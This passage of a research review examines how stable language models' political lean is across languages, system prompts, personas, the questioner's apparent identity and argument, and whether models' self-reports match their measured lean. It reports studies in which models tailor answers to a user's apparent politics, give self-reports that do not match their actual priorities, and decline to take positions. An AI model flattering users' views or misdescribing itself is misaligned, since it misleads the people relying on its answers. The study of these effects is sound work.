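Large shared shifts do occur. In the Swiss study, all eight models moved away from the left when referenda replaced the questionnaire. Reasoning moved Qwen's economic scores left on average. The ten opening sentences produced almost no shared shift, which is to be expected because they differ by only a few words.

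Even a reliable ranking may not predict what a model does. Sakhawat and colleagues also asked the 26 models to rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles. A model's economic score did not predict how badly it misjudged right-leaning articles, and they found no significant relation between lean and errors in their other tests. They could have missed a moderate relation, because they had only 26 models and almost all were in the same quarter of the compass. The reference ratings were also for news outlets rather than individual articles, which adds noise.

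A self-report describes a model's own position, not its rank among other models. If a model scores several points left of centre, the self-report "my answers to this questionnaire lean left" stays true under the paraphrases that researchers have tried on recent models. A self-report of a precise score would not reliably stay true, because it would also need to specify the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the model version.

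## Whether the lean is the same in every language

People use the same assistants in dozens of languages, but researchers run most political tests in English. A model could have one set of opinions in every language, in which case a translated question is just another paraphrase, as Moore and colleagues treated it in their consistency test. Or it could have separate opinions for each language, perhaps because the German text it learned from differs politically from the English text. A self-report that is accurate in English would also be accurate in German if the model has one set of opinions, but only by chance if it has separate ones.

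### Changing a model's opinions in English

If a model's answers differed between languages, that would suggest it has separate opinions in each one, but matching answers could still come from separate opinions that happen to agree. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, therefore changed two models' opinions using only English text and checked whether their opinions in other languages changed too.

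One study first tested 15 unmodified models on the 239 policy statements that Ceron and colleagues had used, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, passed at least half of the tests for stable answers. Across these six, overall lean in the other four languages didn't differ significantly from overall lean in English. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian. The models didn't reproduce the considerable differences in average political stance that surveys find between some European countries.

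The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 on statements from English-language party manifestos. They made left-wing answers to each statement more likely and right-wing answers less likely in one version of each model, and did the reverse in another. The models' answers shifted almost uniformly in all five languages. Phi showed no significant language differences afterwards, and Llama showed one, on the welfare state, after the right-wing training.

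Gurgurov and colleagues got a similar result without retraining. They used English texts to find a liberal-conservative direction in Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity, then pushed the activity along that direction while the model answered. Its answers also shifted politically in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The Turkish result is less convincing because, at one setting, pushing the model towards liberal answers raised the number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62.

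Both experiments are good evidence against fully separate opinions, at least in small models and mostly in Western languages. They show that changes transfer between languages, but the lean itself could still differ. Suppose a model scores −5 in English and −3 in French, and English training moves both scores two points to the right. The change has transferred completely, but the two-point gap remains. A model could have a shared lean plus a fixed offset for each language, which neither hypothesis describes.

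### How large the shifts are

Gurgurov and colleagues also gave the Political Compass Test to seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instruction in each. Every model's scores differed significantly between languages on both the social and economic axes. The 14 languages form 91 pairs, and larger models generally had more pairs that differed significantly. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, 28 pairs differed on the social axis and 36 on the economic axis. For the 32-billion version, the numbers were 53 and 44.

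More of the gaps between languages are statistically significant in the larger Aya model than in the smaller one, but the gaps themselves may well be smaller. The larger model's positions formed a tight left-libertarian cluster in nearly every language, while the smaller model's were scattered over several quadrants of the political compass. The researchers suggest that larger models develop more finely differentiated political representations across languages. A simpler explanation is that a gap of the same size is easier to detect when scores are less noisy.

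The best evidence on a fairly recent commercial model comes from *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026). They gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the same test, presenting each statement in a fresh conversation and repeating the whole test four times. The table shows each model's French score minus its English score, so a negative number means the model scored further left or more libertarian in French.

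| Model | Economic shift (95% interval) | Social shift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +4.78 (1.94 to 7.94) | +4.18 (2.78 to 5.65) |
| GPT-4o | −0.94 (−3.69 to 2.13) | −2.41 (−4.15 to −0.91) |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.72 (−3.13 to −0.50) | −0.83 (−1.81 to 0.12) |
| Qwen 2.5 | +0.31 (−0.84 to 1.56) | −0.63 (−1.91 to 0.65) |
| Mistral Large | −1.31 (−3.19 to 0.94) | −2.04 (−3.54 to −0.65) |

The intervals come from redrawing the statements at random, so they show how much each shift depends on a few statements. Without GPT-3.5, the average size of the shift was 1.1 points on the economic axis and 1.5 on the social axis. In Spanish, GPT-5.2 barely moved on economics (−0.09), while Mistral Large moved 1.7 points left.

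All five models scored left of centre on economics in all three languages, and only GPT-3.5 in French fell outside the libertarian half of the compass. The order of the models was much less stable. Between four and five of the ten possible pairs swapped places when the language changed from English, and a random order would swap five on average. However, the five English economic scores were within 1.4 points of each other, so the models were too close together for their order to mean much in any language.

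Other studies cover more languages, but their measurements are weaker. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Helwe and colleagues that tested 15 models in 33 languages. Changing the language spread a model's positions about two and a half times as far as assigning it a nationality did, although machine translation may have contributed. *Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) also used 33 languages and reported a small DeepSeek model's average stance in each. Many of the 95% intervals include zero. The scale runs from strong disagreement to strong agreement, so some of the differences between languages could reflect how readily the model agrees with statements in each one.

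### Four possible causes

A score can shift between languages because the translation is wrong, the model is bad at the language, text from different regions has different politics, or the model really is disposed to answer differently. The first two are faults in the measurement. Differences in regional text could cause a real difference in disposition, so evidence for the third explanation would also support the fourth.

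*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites evidence that machine translation can change a statement's political stance. To check whether this explained the shifts they found between languages, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the translation program DeepL to make new Spanish and French versions from the English. With the official versions, 13 shifts had intervals that excluded zero at the 90% level or higher. With the new translations, 12 of those 13 kept their direction and still excluded zero. A mistranslated statement should also push most models the same way, since they all read the same text. In French, GPT-3.5 moved almost five points right and GPT-5.2 moved nearly two points left, which mistranslation is unlikely to explain.

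Wording matters a lot more than this suggests, though. The researchers also reworded the statements by translating them into German and back. In English alone, this moved four of the five models' economic scores to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, about as much as switching to French moved most models. GPT-3.5's shift of 2.1 points between English and Spanish disappeared. Three other models gained a leftward Spanish shift they hadn't had before, probably in large part because the English scores they were compared with had moved right. (Translating a statement twice can also change its meaning, so this is a harsher test than a careful paraphrase.)

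A model that doesn't understand a language well may give more unusable answers, or answer at random and score closer to the centre. Gurgurov and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 0.5 unusable answers out of 62 in English and 29.3 in Russian. They call these figures percentages in their text but label them as counts in the table, and the reported spreads fit counts. The larger Aya model gave 24.8 in Persian.

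Missing answers can make a model appear to have a political lean. If they count as zero, the fixed offsets in the scoring formula put a blank answer sheet at +0.38 on the economic axis and +2.41 on the social axis, in the authoritarian right quadrant. That could affect the larger Aya model's Persian score, but it can't explain why the smaller Aya model landed in the same quadrant in Turkish, where it averaged only 0.7 unusable answers.

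GPT-3.5's answers to the official French version and the new translation correlated at 0.83 across the 62 statements. Random answers wouldn't correlate that strongly, so its French scores, both close to zero, don't look like the result of weak ability. The cause of its large French shift is unclear.

If weak ability in a language were the main cause, scores should shift most in languages with little training text. Debevc and colleagues didn't find this pattern in the Gemma and Qwen models, whose scores could shift about as much in Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian as in French or German. But *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) describes earlier work in which models gave more authoritarian answers in Urdu and Punjabi, though random answers alone wouldn't produce an authoritarian lean.

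If a model picks up regional politics from the text it learns a language from, its answers in that language should shift toward the views of the people who speak it. The evidence for this on ordinary left–right questions is poor. The models Weeber and colleagues studied didn't reflect the differences between European publics. For each Swiss referendum, Barmettler compared the gap between models' German and French answers with the gap between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons, and found no significant correlation (−0.23). With 48 referenda, the test had only about a 55% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, so a modest regional effect is still possible.

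A shift between languages would count as a real difference in disposition if it reappeared with new translations, new wordings and new questions. GPT-5.2's economic shift in French meets the first two conditions. It was −1.7 points with the official translation, −1.6 with DeepL's and −3.1 with the reworded statements. But when Levy Yeyati and colleagues switched to a second political questionnaire, different models shifted, and some shifts changed size or direction. GPT-5.2, for example, moved left in Spanish on the second questionnaire after barely moving on the first.

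We would expect this if language changes the answers to particular questions more than it changes a general lean. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports this mixture in a study that varied language and wording together. Some questions got the same answer in every language and others did not. In the notation for the three views, more of the language effect would then be in c, the shift specific to an issue, than in b, the shift on every issue.

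### Small shifts in score and large changes in votes

Two results seem to conflict. The language shifts of about 0.5 to 0.8 points in Debevc and colleagues' tests were small enough that personas such as "libertarian left" and "authoritarian right" usually kept their relative positions in all 14 languages. Yet when Barmettler put the 48 Swiss referenda to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh, some of them changed their votes constantly:

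| Model | Same vote in every language | Yes votes: German | French | Italian | Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
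| Mistral Large | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

The Swiss government wrote all four versions of the texts, so machine translation played no part. Mistral's Romansh figure calls for some caution because the model refused to answer 42% of the time. If refusals counted as no, its yes rate would be about 48%, still far above its German rate.

Both results can be true because changes in individual votes can cancel out in the average. Yes was the progressive answer in 23 of the 40 referenda and the conservative answer in 17. A model that voted no on everything in German and yes on everything in Romansh would therefore reverse every vote, but its apparent lean would move from 43% progressive to 58%. Mistral's and Llama's large swings in yes votes are at least partly of this kind, and look more like a change in willingness to say yes than a change of ideology.

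Differences in method also contribute to the gap between the two results. Debevc and colleagues averaged answer probabilities over many prompts, while Barmettler used one prompt at temperature zero, which can turn a tiny change in probability into a reversed vote. The studies also tested different models, with none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral in Debevc and colleagues' set, and the Swiss results depend heavily on the developer.

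Both results are less informative than they look. Personas can be far apart (two of them differed by 14 points in economic score for one Gemma model), so a language shift of less than a point could hardly have reordered them. Their stable order is therefore little evidence about whether a model near the centre stays on the same side. The figure of 0.5 to 0.8 points is a standard deviation, so with 14 languages we would expect the furthest-left and furthest-right to be roughly 1.7 to 2.7 points apart. The 1.7-point shift that Levy Yeyati and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 is consistent with that range.

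Some of the consistency on the Swiss referenda has little to do with stable opinions. A model that voted yes as rarely as Grok, but at random, would still cast the same vote in all four languages about 61% of the time, so Grok's 83% is weaker evidence of stable opinions than Qwen's. GPT-5.4's near-perfect consistency can't come from mostly voting no, but it could come from memorised results, which would be the same in any language.

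### When the language picks a side

The best evidence for the influence of regional text comes from disputes between countries. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* includes seven disputes in which the two sides speak different languages, such as the one between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean islands. The researchers asked seven models about each dispute in both languages. In 36.7% of cases (18 of 49), the model switched sides when the language changed. GPT-4o mini favoured Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish.

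The researchers report that models tend to support the side whose language the prompt uses. They suggest that a Turkish prompt, for example, makes the model draw more on Turkish texts, which more often take the Turkish side. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the direction of the shift, which random error would not explain.

Some of the reversals probably have causes other than language. The researchers sampled answers at a fairly high temperature and used machine translation for both the questions and the answers. On Kashmir, eight of the nine models in the full study gave inconsistent answers to three English paraphrases of the question. Across 18 issues tested in local languages, DeepSeek departed from its English position on seven, GPT-5 on three and Grok 3 mini on one. No model changed its position that Palestinians are oppressed, in any language tested.

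A left–right score would miss all of this, since favouring Greece over Turkey is neither left-wing nor right-wing, but it still matters for self-reports. If GPT-4o mini said that it didn't take sides in the Aegean dispute, a test in either language would show that this was false. If it said that it favoured Greece, that would be true for Greek users and false for Turkish ones.

### Whether an English self-report holds in other languages

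If a model leans clearly left in English, its statement "my answers lean left" will usually be true in other major languages too. The size of the lean is much less consistent across languages. If language shifts scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.8 points, the difference between two randomly chosen languages has a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.1. GPT-5.2, which scores −5.7 in English, is then very unlikely to be right of centre in another language. A model that scores −1 in English would be right of centre in roughly 8% to 19% of other languages, assuming the shifts are normally distributed.

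Those odds come from open models of at most 32 billion parameters, and commercial models shifted somewhat more between English and French. The odds also apply only to the overall score. A self-report about particular policies could be accurate for GPT-5.4 in all four Swiss languages but wrong for Mistral when the user switches from German to Italian.

None of these studies asked the models to describe their own politics in each language. The self-report could also change with the language, and not necessarily in the same direction as the answers.

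## How the system prompt and the apparent questioner change the answers

An operator can change a model's instructions with one line of system prompt, and a user can change who seems to be asking. Either can change the answers a lot, so it matters what "the model" refers to when someone says that it leans left.

### Weights, prompts and products

A name like Grok or Claude can mean the weights (the numbers that training produces), the weights running with a particular system prompt, or the whole product. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) uses "model" for the weights and "AI system" for the product, which adds a system prompt, filters that block or alter text, and the software that serves the answers.

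Suppose a model leans left with no system prompt, and a news site deploys it with instructions to argue the conservative case. "This model leans left" is then true of the weights but false of the site's assistant. If the assistant says "I lean left", it isn't clear which of the two it is describing.

Most political tests run the model with little or no system prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel used none. Timoneda set out to measure products, but reached the three commercial ones through their developers' APIs, which don't normally include the consumer app's system prompt. *PoliticsBench* quotes a line from xAI's published prompt for Grok that lets it ignore a format the user imposes on a subjective political question. A forced-choice test could therefore give different results in the app than on the model without that prompt.

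Grok's political answers have also changed over time. Timoneda reports that xAI promised in 2023 to make Grok more neutral after an early audit found a left lean, and that by 2025 it had moved Grok's answers to the right on a fixed set of questions. Timoneda also compared two releases and found that Grok 4.3 stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones, while its average position stayed about the same. Neither change shows the effect of the system prompt alone, because a new release can also bring new weights, and outsiders usually can't tell which changed. Experiments that keep the weights fixed can isolate that effect.

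### Telling a model which politics to adopt

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment. Seven open models took the Political Compass Test while impersonating 200,000 invented people, such as a historian from Ankara or a Sri Lankan athletics coach. The researchers then repeated the test with "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" added to each person's description. The table shows how far the labels moved each model's average score on the test's scales, which run from −10 to +10. Positive numbers are shifts to the right or towards authoritarianism.

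| Model | Right-authoritarian: economic | Right-authoritarian: social | Left-libertarian: economic | Left-libertarian: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
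| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved the three large models by about 5 points on economics and 7 on social questions, while the left-libertarian label moved them by only about 1 and 2 points, respectively. Three of the four small models moved right on economics when told to play a left-libertarian, perhaps because "libertarian" implies support for free markets in American usage.

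These labels name the corners of the test's chart, so they are close to a best case for steering. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found much weaker effects when a system prompt told models to answer from a "left" or "right" position. Their test counted "yes" answers to 200 questions about economic and personal freedom. Most models, including GPT-4.1, hardly changed. The clearest exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and a small Gemma model. A system prompt that spelled out the ideology's position on nine issues worked no better. Putting four example questions with left-wing or right-wing answers in the user's message had a larger effect, mainly on economic questions.

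Even that effect is doubtful for most of the models. When the researchers inverted the test questions, so that "yes" became the less liberal answer, the shift reversed in every model except the Gemma and GPT-5 ones. A model that had adopted a political position would have switched its yes and no answers to stay consistent with it. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the models' training data may have included similar questionnaires.

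Their final test mixed both versions of the questions. The two GPT-5 models still shifted on both axes in all six languages tested, while Llama 3.3 70B barely moved in English. The same Llama model had moved 5 to 7 points under Bernardelle and colleagues' right-authoritarian label, so a model's apparent steerability depends heavily on the method used to steer it.

System prompts can also shift a model's slant by degrees. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Gemma 3 12B rewrote people's opinions as social media posts under seven system prompts, ranging from strongly pro-conservative to strongly pro-liberal. As the prompts became more liberal, the slant it added became more favourable to Hillary Clinton and less favourable to Donald Trump. This fits the dispositional view better than the artefact view, because the shift follows the political meaning of the prompt.

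### Why playing a conservative doesn't rule out a left lean

A model that can sound left-wing or right-wing on request can still have a political lean of its own. Its default lean is the one it shows when nobody tells it which side to take. Answers given in an assigned persona show what the model can produce on instruction. They can differ from the default, and both can be stable.

Bernardelle and colleagues' results suggest that a model's default answers are more typical of it than its answers in other settings, which makes persona results weaker evidence against a default lean. Without political labels, their 200,000 personas still gave mostly left-libertarian answers in all seven models, although the large models' answers covered between 37% and 49% of the chart. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT's default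 answers correlated at 0.957 with those it gave as a Democrat, but at −0.118 with those it gave for the conservative party.

Personas do rule out the stronger claim that a model's weights fix its politics whatever the prompt. If an operator gives every user the same persona, the product has that persona's political lean.

### The operator's persona and the user's identity

An assigned persona doesn't stop a model from shifting its answers towards its user's politics. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on short news items with evidence for both a left-wing and a right-wing position. The prompts included a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, both or neither. Three models scored each reply from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The researchers also gave five of the 13 models a political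 persona.

For DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the persona explained 21% to 25% of the variation in the scores, more than the user's identity did. But the presence of a persona explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how much the user's identity shifted the reply, so the effects of the operator's instruction and the user's identity mostly added together. If this holds more widely, researchers could predict a model's answers in an untested combination of settings from its answers in tested ones, as the dispositional view requires.

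Models differ in whether they respond more to a description of the user or to the user's stated opinion. Changing the description from left-wing to right-wing moved Kimi K2.5 by 15.8 points and Llama 3.3 70B by 4.6. Changing the stated opinion from left-wing to right-wing moved Llama 10.3 points toward the user and Kimi 5.2 points away. Across the 13 models, the two kinds of susceptibility had a rank correlation of −0.76. A test that used only stated opinions would not have shown how strongly Kimi responds to user descriptions.

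These sizes should be read with some caution. The prompt told each model that it was "providing an analysis for a user" with the given background and instructed it not to mention that background. This could reasonably be taken as a request to tailor the analysis discreetly. Two of the three judges were among the 13 models tested, so they scored their own replies as well. In a check of 100 replies, the judges' average scores correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings.

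### The same questions from a different questioner

Törnberg and Schimmel applied this idea to the standard tests of political lean. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The left-leaning default scores came from a first round with no stated questioner. In a second round, they asked the models three sets of questions under six conditions: the Political Compass Test, Pew's typology quiz and the 500 Pew survey questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses.

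The prompts differed only in a sentence before the question. One version read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat". Other versions introduced the questioner as a university researcher auditing language models, a researcher at the progressive Center for American Progress, or a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation.

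For the survey questions, the researchers measured whether a model's answer was closer to Democrats' answers or Republicans'. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest total movement that would turn one distribution of answers into the other. Suppose a question has four ordered options and the model picks the first. If Democrats split 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, matching them means moving 20% of the answers by one step, 10% by two and 10% by three, for a distance of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. If Republicans split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the distance is 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.0, so the model is closer to the Democrats.

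The researchers also ran a probe on the 30 most partisan questions. Before answering, each model had to name the option the person asking wanted to hear. The table gives the range across the six models for the main test and the average for the probe.

| Stated questioner | Answers closer to Democrats | Democratic answer named as the one wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
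| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

All six models gave answers closer to those of Republicans on most of the 500 questions when the questioner appeared to be a conservative Republican. On the Political Compass Test, scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 went from −1.07 to +0.47 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.26 to +0.73. GPT-4o moved from −1.12 to −0.50, which is still left of centre. Chance can't explain shifts of this size, because three further runs and one at temperature zero gave nearly the same results.

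Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that standard tests partly measure how models adapt their answers to the questioner they infer. When asked which answer the questioner wanted, the models picked the Democratic one almost as often with no stated questioner as with a declared progressive. When asked to describe the likely questioner, they named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. On this account, some of the left lean comes from tailoring answers to please an imagined academic. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the default lean is real and don't claim that it would disappear under a neutral prompt.

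### Limited room on the left

The models moved much further right for a conservative questioner than they moved left for a progressive one. Törnberg and Schimmel put the ratio at 8 to 1, but that figure depends heavily on the method of analysis. Another of their analyses gives about 13 to 1, and when they averaged four runs, the models moved no closer to Democrats for a progressive questioner, so there was no meaningful ratio.

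The distance measure is poor at detecting a leftward shift. If a model already gives the typical Democratic answer and switches to a more left-wing one, it moves away from both Democrats and Republicans. The share of answers closer to Democrats doesn't have this problem, but it started at 70–77%, so it had limited room to rise.

Comparing odds accounts for the limited room for a leftward shift. At the middle of each range in the table, a conservative questioner divides the odds of a Democrat-leaning answer by about 7, and a progressive questioner multiplies them by about 3. The rightward shift is still larger, but by much less than 8 to 1. Models do accommodate liberals in other tests. In *Framing the Narrative*, a biography identifying the user as liberal moved every model with enough data towards liberal positions.

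The imbalance isn't specific evidence of accommodation either, because any model that starts on the left has further to go to reach the right. The large models that Bernardelle and colleagues tested moved three to four times as far for the right-authoritarian label as for the left-libertarian one. Those prompts told the models whom to play, so they didn't need to guess a questioner's views.

### Pleasing the questioner or following an instruction

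A model might take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as information about the person asking, or as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would. Törnberg and Schimmel think some of the shift probably comes from following an instruction, but give two reasons why this can't be the only cause.

The models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right for the conservative questioner (r = 0.80). The researchers argue that a model committed to left-wing positions should have resisted. But the same pattern would appear if all six models obeyed an instruction to answer as a Republican and ended up in roughly the same place, because those that started further left would have moved further. With only six models, the correlation also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

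Their other reason is that, in the probe, the models expected the unnamed questioner to want the Democratic answer even without any instruction. This is more persuasive, but the expectation could be a result of the models' lean rather than its cause. A model that treats the Democratic answer as correct might assume that the questioner wants the correct answer. The models also rated the unnamed questioner's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost the exact midpoint. That is hard to reconcile with an imagined questioner who wants the left-wing answer three-quarters of the time.

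Prompts that don't resemble an instruction provide better evidence of accommodation. The models also moved right, though less far, when the prompt included "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation studying policy attitudes."

The cues in Timoneda's experiment look even less like instructions. In 7,500 conversations with six current systems, scripted users revealed their views through small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 moved towards every user's view. Grok 4.3 moved towards conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers, and Gemma 4 declined to take a position with anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time, but did not adopt their views, and it answered almost nobody else.

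All six systems agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so the ones that held back on abortion could accommodate users. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave firm answers no matter who was asking. Accommodation therefore depends on the developer and the issue. Törnberg and Schimmel's forced-choice format may have made it look more widespread by requiring an answer from models that would otherwise often decline.

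An average score would hide these differences. Timoneda points out that a system that refuses everyone and one that mirrors each user could both score at the midpoint.

### Whether the lean lasts under argument

*PoliticsBench* found little sign that a model's political lean fades or reverses as a conversation goes on. Each of its 20 role-plays had four stages, with increasing pressure on the models to take a stand. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the average change from the first stage to the last was 0.6 points, and no model changed by more than 8.5 points.

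That is good evidence against gradual drift, but weaker evidence that the lean holds under pressure. The scenarios pressed the models to take a position but didn't consistently push them to one side, and shifts in opposite directions could cancel out across 20 topics. The benchmark also can't separate the model's tendencies from those of the character it is playing. Grok shifted the most, but that result needs particular caution because the paper gives three different overall scores for Grok, from −7.8 to −22.7.

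Direct argument moves models further. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models, all now old, neutrally worded questions on up to 107 disputed issues, not all of them political, with and without published human arguments for one or both sides. Without arguments, the models took the same side at least 95% of the time in 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue. Arguments could overturn some of these firm positions. When Llama 3.1 405B saw only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. When one argument in favour was added, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time.

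The scores suggest that most positions didn't change, although the researchers call the models open-minded. The scores run from 0 to 100 and count only arguments that reverse a model's position. By the researchers' formula, a model that started with firm positions but always switched to the side with more arguments would score about 33. The five models tested on all the issues scored between 5 and 7.

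Adding arguments to the prompt also changed whether a model would answer. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control 83% of the time when asked directly, but its refusals disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. A claim by the model that it doesn't take sides on gun control would therefore have been mostly true when it was asked directly but false when the prompt included arguments.

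Other studies differ on how much arguments affect models' positions. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that models reversed their position when given counter-arguments. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Grok 3 mini changed position on five of 24 issues across all prompt types, compared with 19 for a small Mistral model. Changing the language moved positions more than supplying opposing arguments did. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that models changed their stance less often as conversations with people went on.

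In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had simulated users argue with four open Qwen and Llama models over Political Compass statements for five turns. Between the first turn and the last, the rate at which the models endorsed the user's argument rose from 40% to 68% for progressive positions and from 7% to 27% for conservative ones. Even in the last turn, the models endorsed conservative arguments less often than they had endorsed progressive ones in the first.

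### Separating a default lean from accommodation

A simple equation shows why a standard test can't tell the two apart. Write a model's average answer as

answer = d + kq

where d is its lean when the questioner seems politically neutral, q is the questioner's apparent politics, and k is how strongly the model accommodates. A test with no stated questioner measures d + kq₀, where q₀ is whatever politics the model assumes. The result could be left-wing because d is, or because q₀ is.

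Törnberg and Schimmel's data allow two rough estimates, which are far apart. The first assumes that the answer a model expects the questioner to want is a good measure of q. A straight line through the two partisan conditions then implies that about 56% of the model's answers would be closer to Democrats if the questioner were equally likely to want either party's answer, compared with about 74% by default. On this estimate, most of the lean on these questions would be accommodation to the questioner.

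Now suppose that the rating of 3.9 out of 7 is the better measure. The assumed questioner is then almost neutral, the corrected figure stays above 70%, and nearly all of the lean belongs to the model. (Both estimates use the middles of ranges, and the first combines results from 30 questions with results from 500.)

Two other results favour the second estimate. The researchers tried three more questioners: an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing homework, and a retiree. If the models lean left mainly to please an academic, replacing the academic with a retiree should move them noticeably to the right. On average, the retiree and the ordinary American each moved them only about 7% as far to the right as the conservative Republican did, and the student didn't move them right. The main exception was GPT-5, which the ordinary American moved 22% as far.

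If accommodation is the main cause of the default lean, and models assume similar questioners, then models that accommodate more should also lean more strongly by default. But GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost the same default score on the Political Compass Test, even though the conservative questioner moved GPT-5's score two and a half times as far as GPT-4o's.

Elbouanani and colleagues rebuilt real online debates with both sides in the same conversation, so a model couldn't please both users at once. The models preferred the left-wing participant in 61% of the relevant comparisons and the right-wing participant in 33%. In the simulated one-user debates, they also endorsed left-wing users' arguments about 14 percentage points more often than right-wing users' arguments for the same position. A tendency to agree with whoever is speaking can't easily explain either result. But the left-wing and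 right-wing users gave different reasons for the same position, so the models may have been responding to the reasons more than to the person.

The same study traced this preference partly to the weights. After further training on Wikipedia articles, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model favoured left-wing over right-wing users by 13 points. After training on the same topics from Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, the gap was −1 point. Both tests used the same script for the users and conversations, so the difference must have come from the training text.

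A cleaner test would collect the model's guess about the questioner in a separate conversation from its answer, so that neither could influence the other. The prompts would state political identities from far left through center to far right, in wording that couldn't be mistaken for an instruction. The test would also include a condition in which no person will read the answer. If the left lean disappeared whenever the model took its audience to be neutral or absent, the lean would be accommodation. If it stayed, the model would have a default lean, and k would show how far each user can move it.

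## How much of a wrong self-report instability can explain

A self-report can be wrong because the model's lean changes with the setting. GPT-5 switched from left-leaning to right-leaning answers for a conservative questioner, so "my answers lean left" couldn't be true in both settings, even with better self-knowledge. But if a model scores left of centre under every wording and its self-report is neutral, instability doesn't explain the error.

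Models can misreport their priorities even when those priorities are fairly stable. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models from four families choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each described by four attributes such as safety. For each model, they fitted a formula that gave every attribute a weight based on the model's choices. It correctly predicted 80% of choices on new problems, which suggests that the models' priorities were fairly stable. Yet the attribute a model named as most important matched the one that contributed most in the formula only 61% of the time. Some mismatches may not be errors, because two attributes can contribute almost equally and the formula is only an approximation. Naming attributes at random would match 25% of the time, so the reports contained some information about the models' priorities,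 but far less than the choices did.

### What unreliable measurement can hide

Suppose researchers ask many models to place themselves on a left–right scale and then measure each model's lean. The correction for comparing two political tests applies here too, with the self-report in place of one test:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the self-report × reliability of the measured lean)

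Independent random errors increase each measurement's variance but don't change the covariance between the two measurements. Reliability is the true variance divided by the total variance. Since a correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

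Suppose the self-reports have a reliability of 0.9 and the measured lean has a reliability of 0.5. Even if models reported their lean perfectly, the two measures would correlate at only √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67. An observed correlation of 0.2 would then imply a true correlation of 0.2/0.67 = 0.30, so instability would explain only a small part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. Differences in lean would still account for only 9% of the variation in what models say about themselves. For instability to explain the whole shortfall, the reliability of the measured lean would have to be about 0.04.

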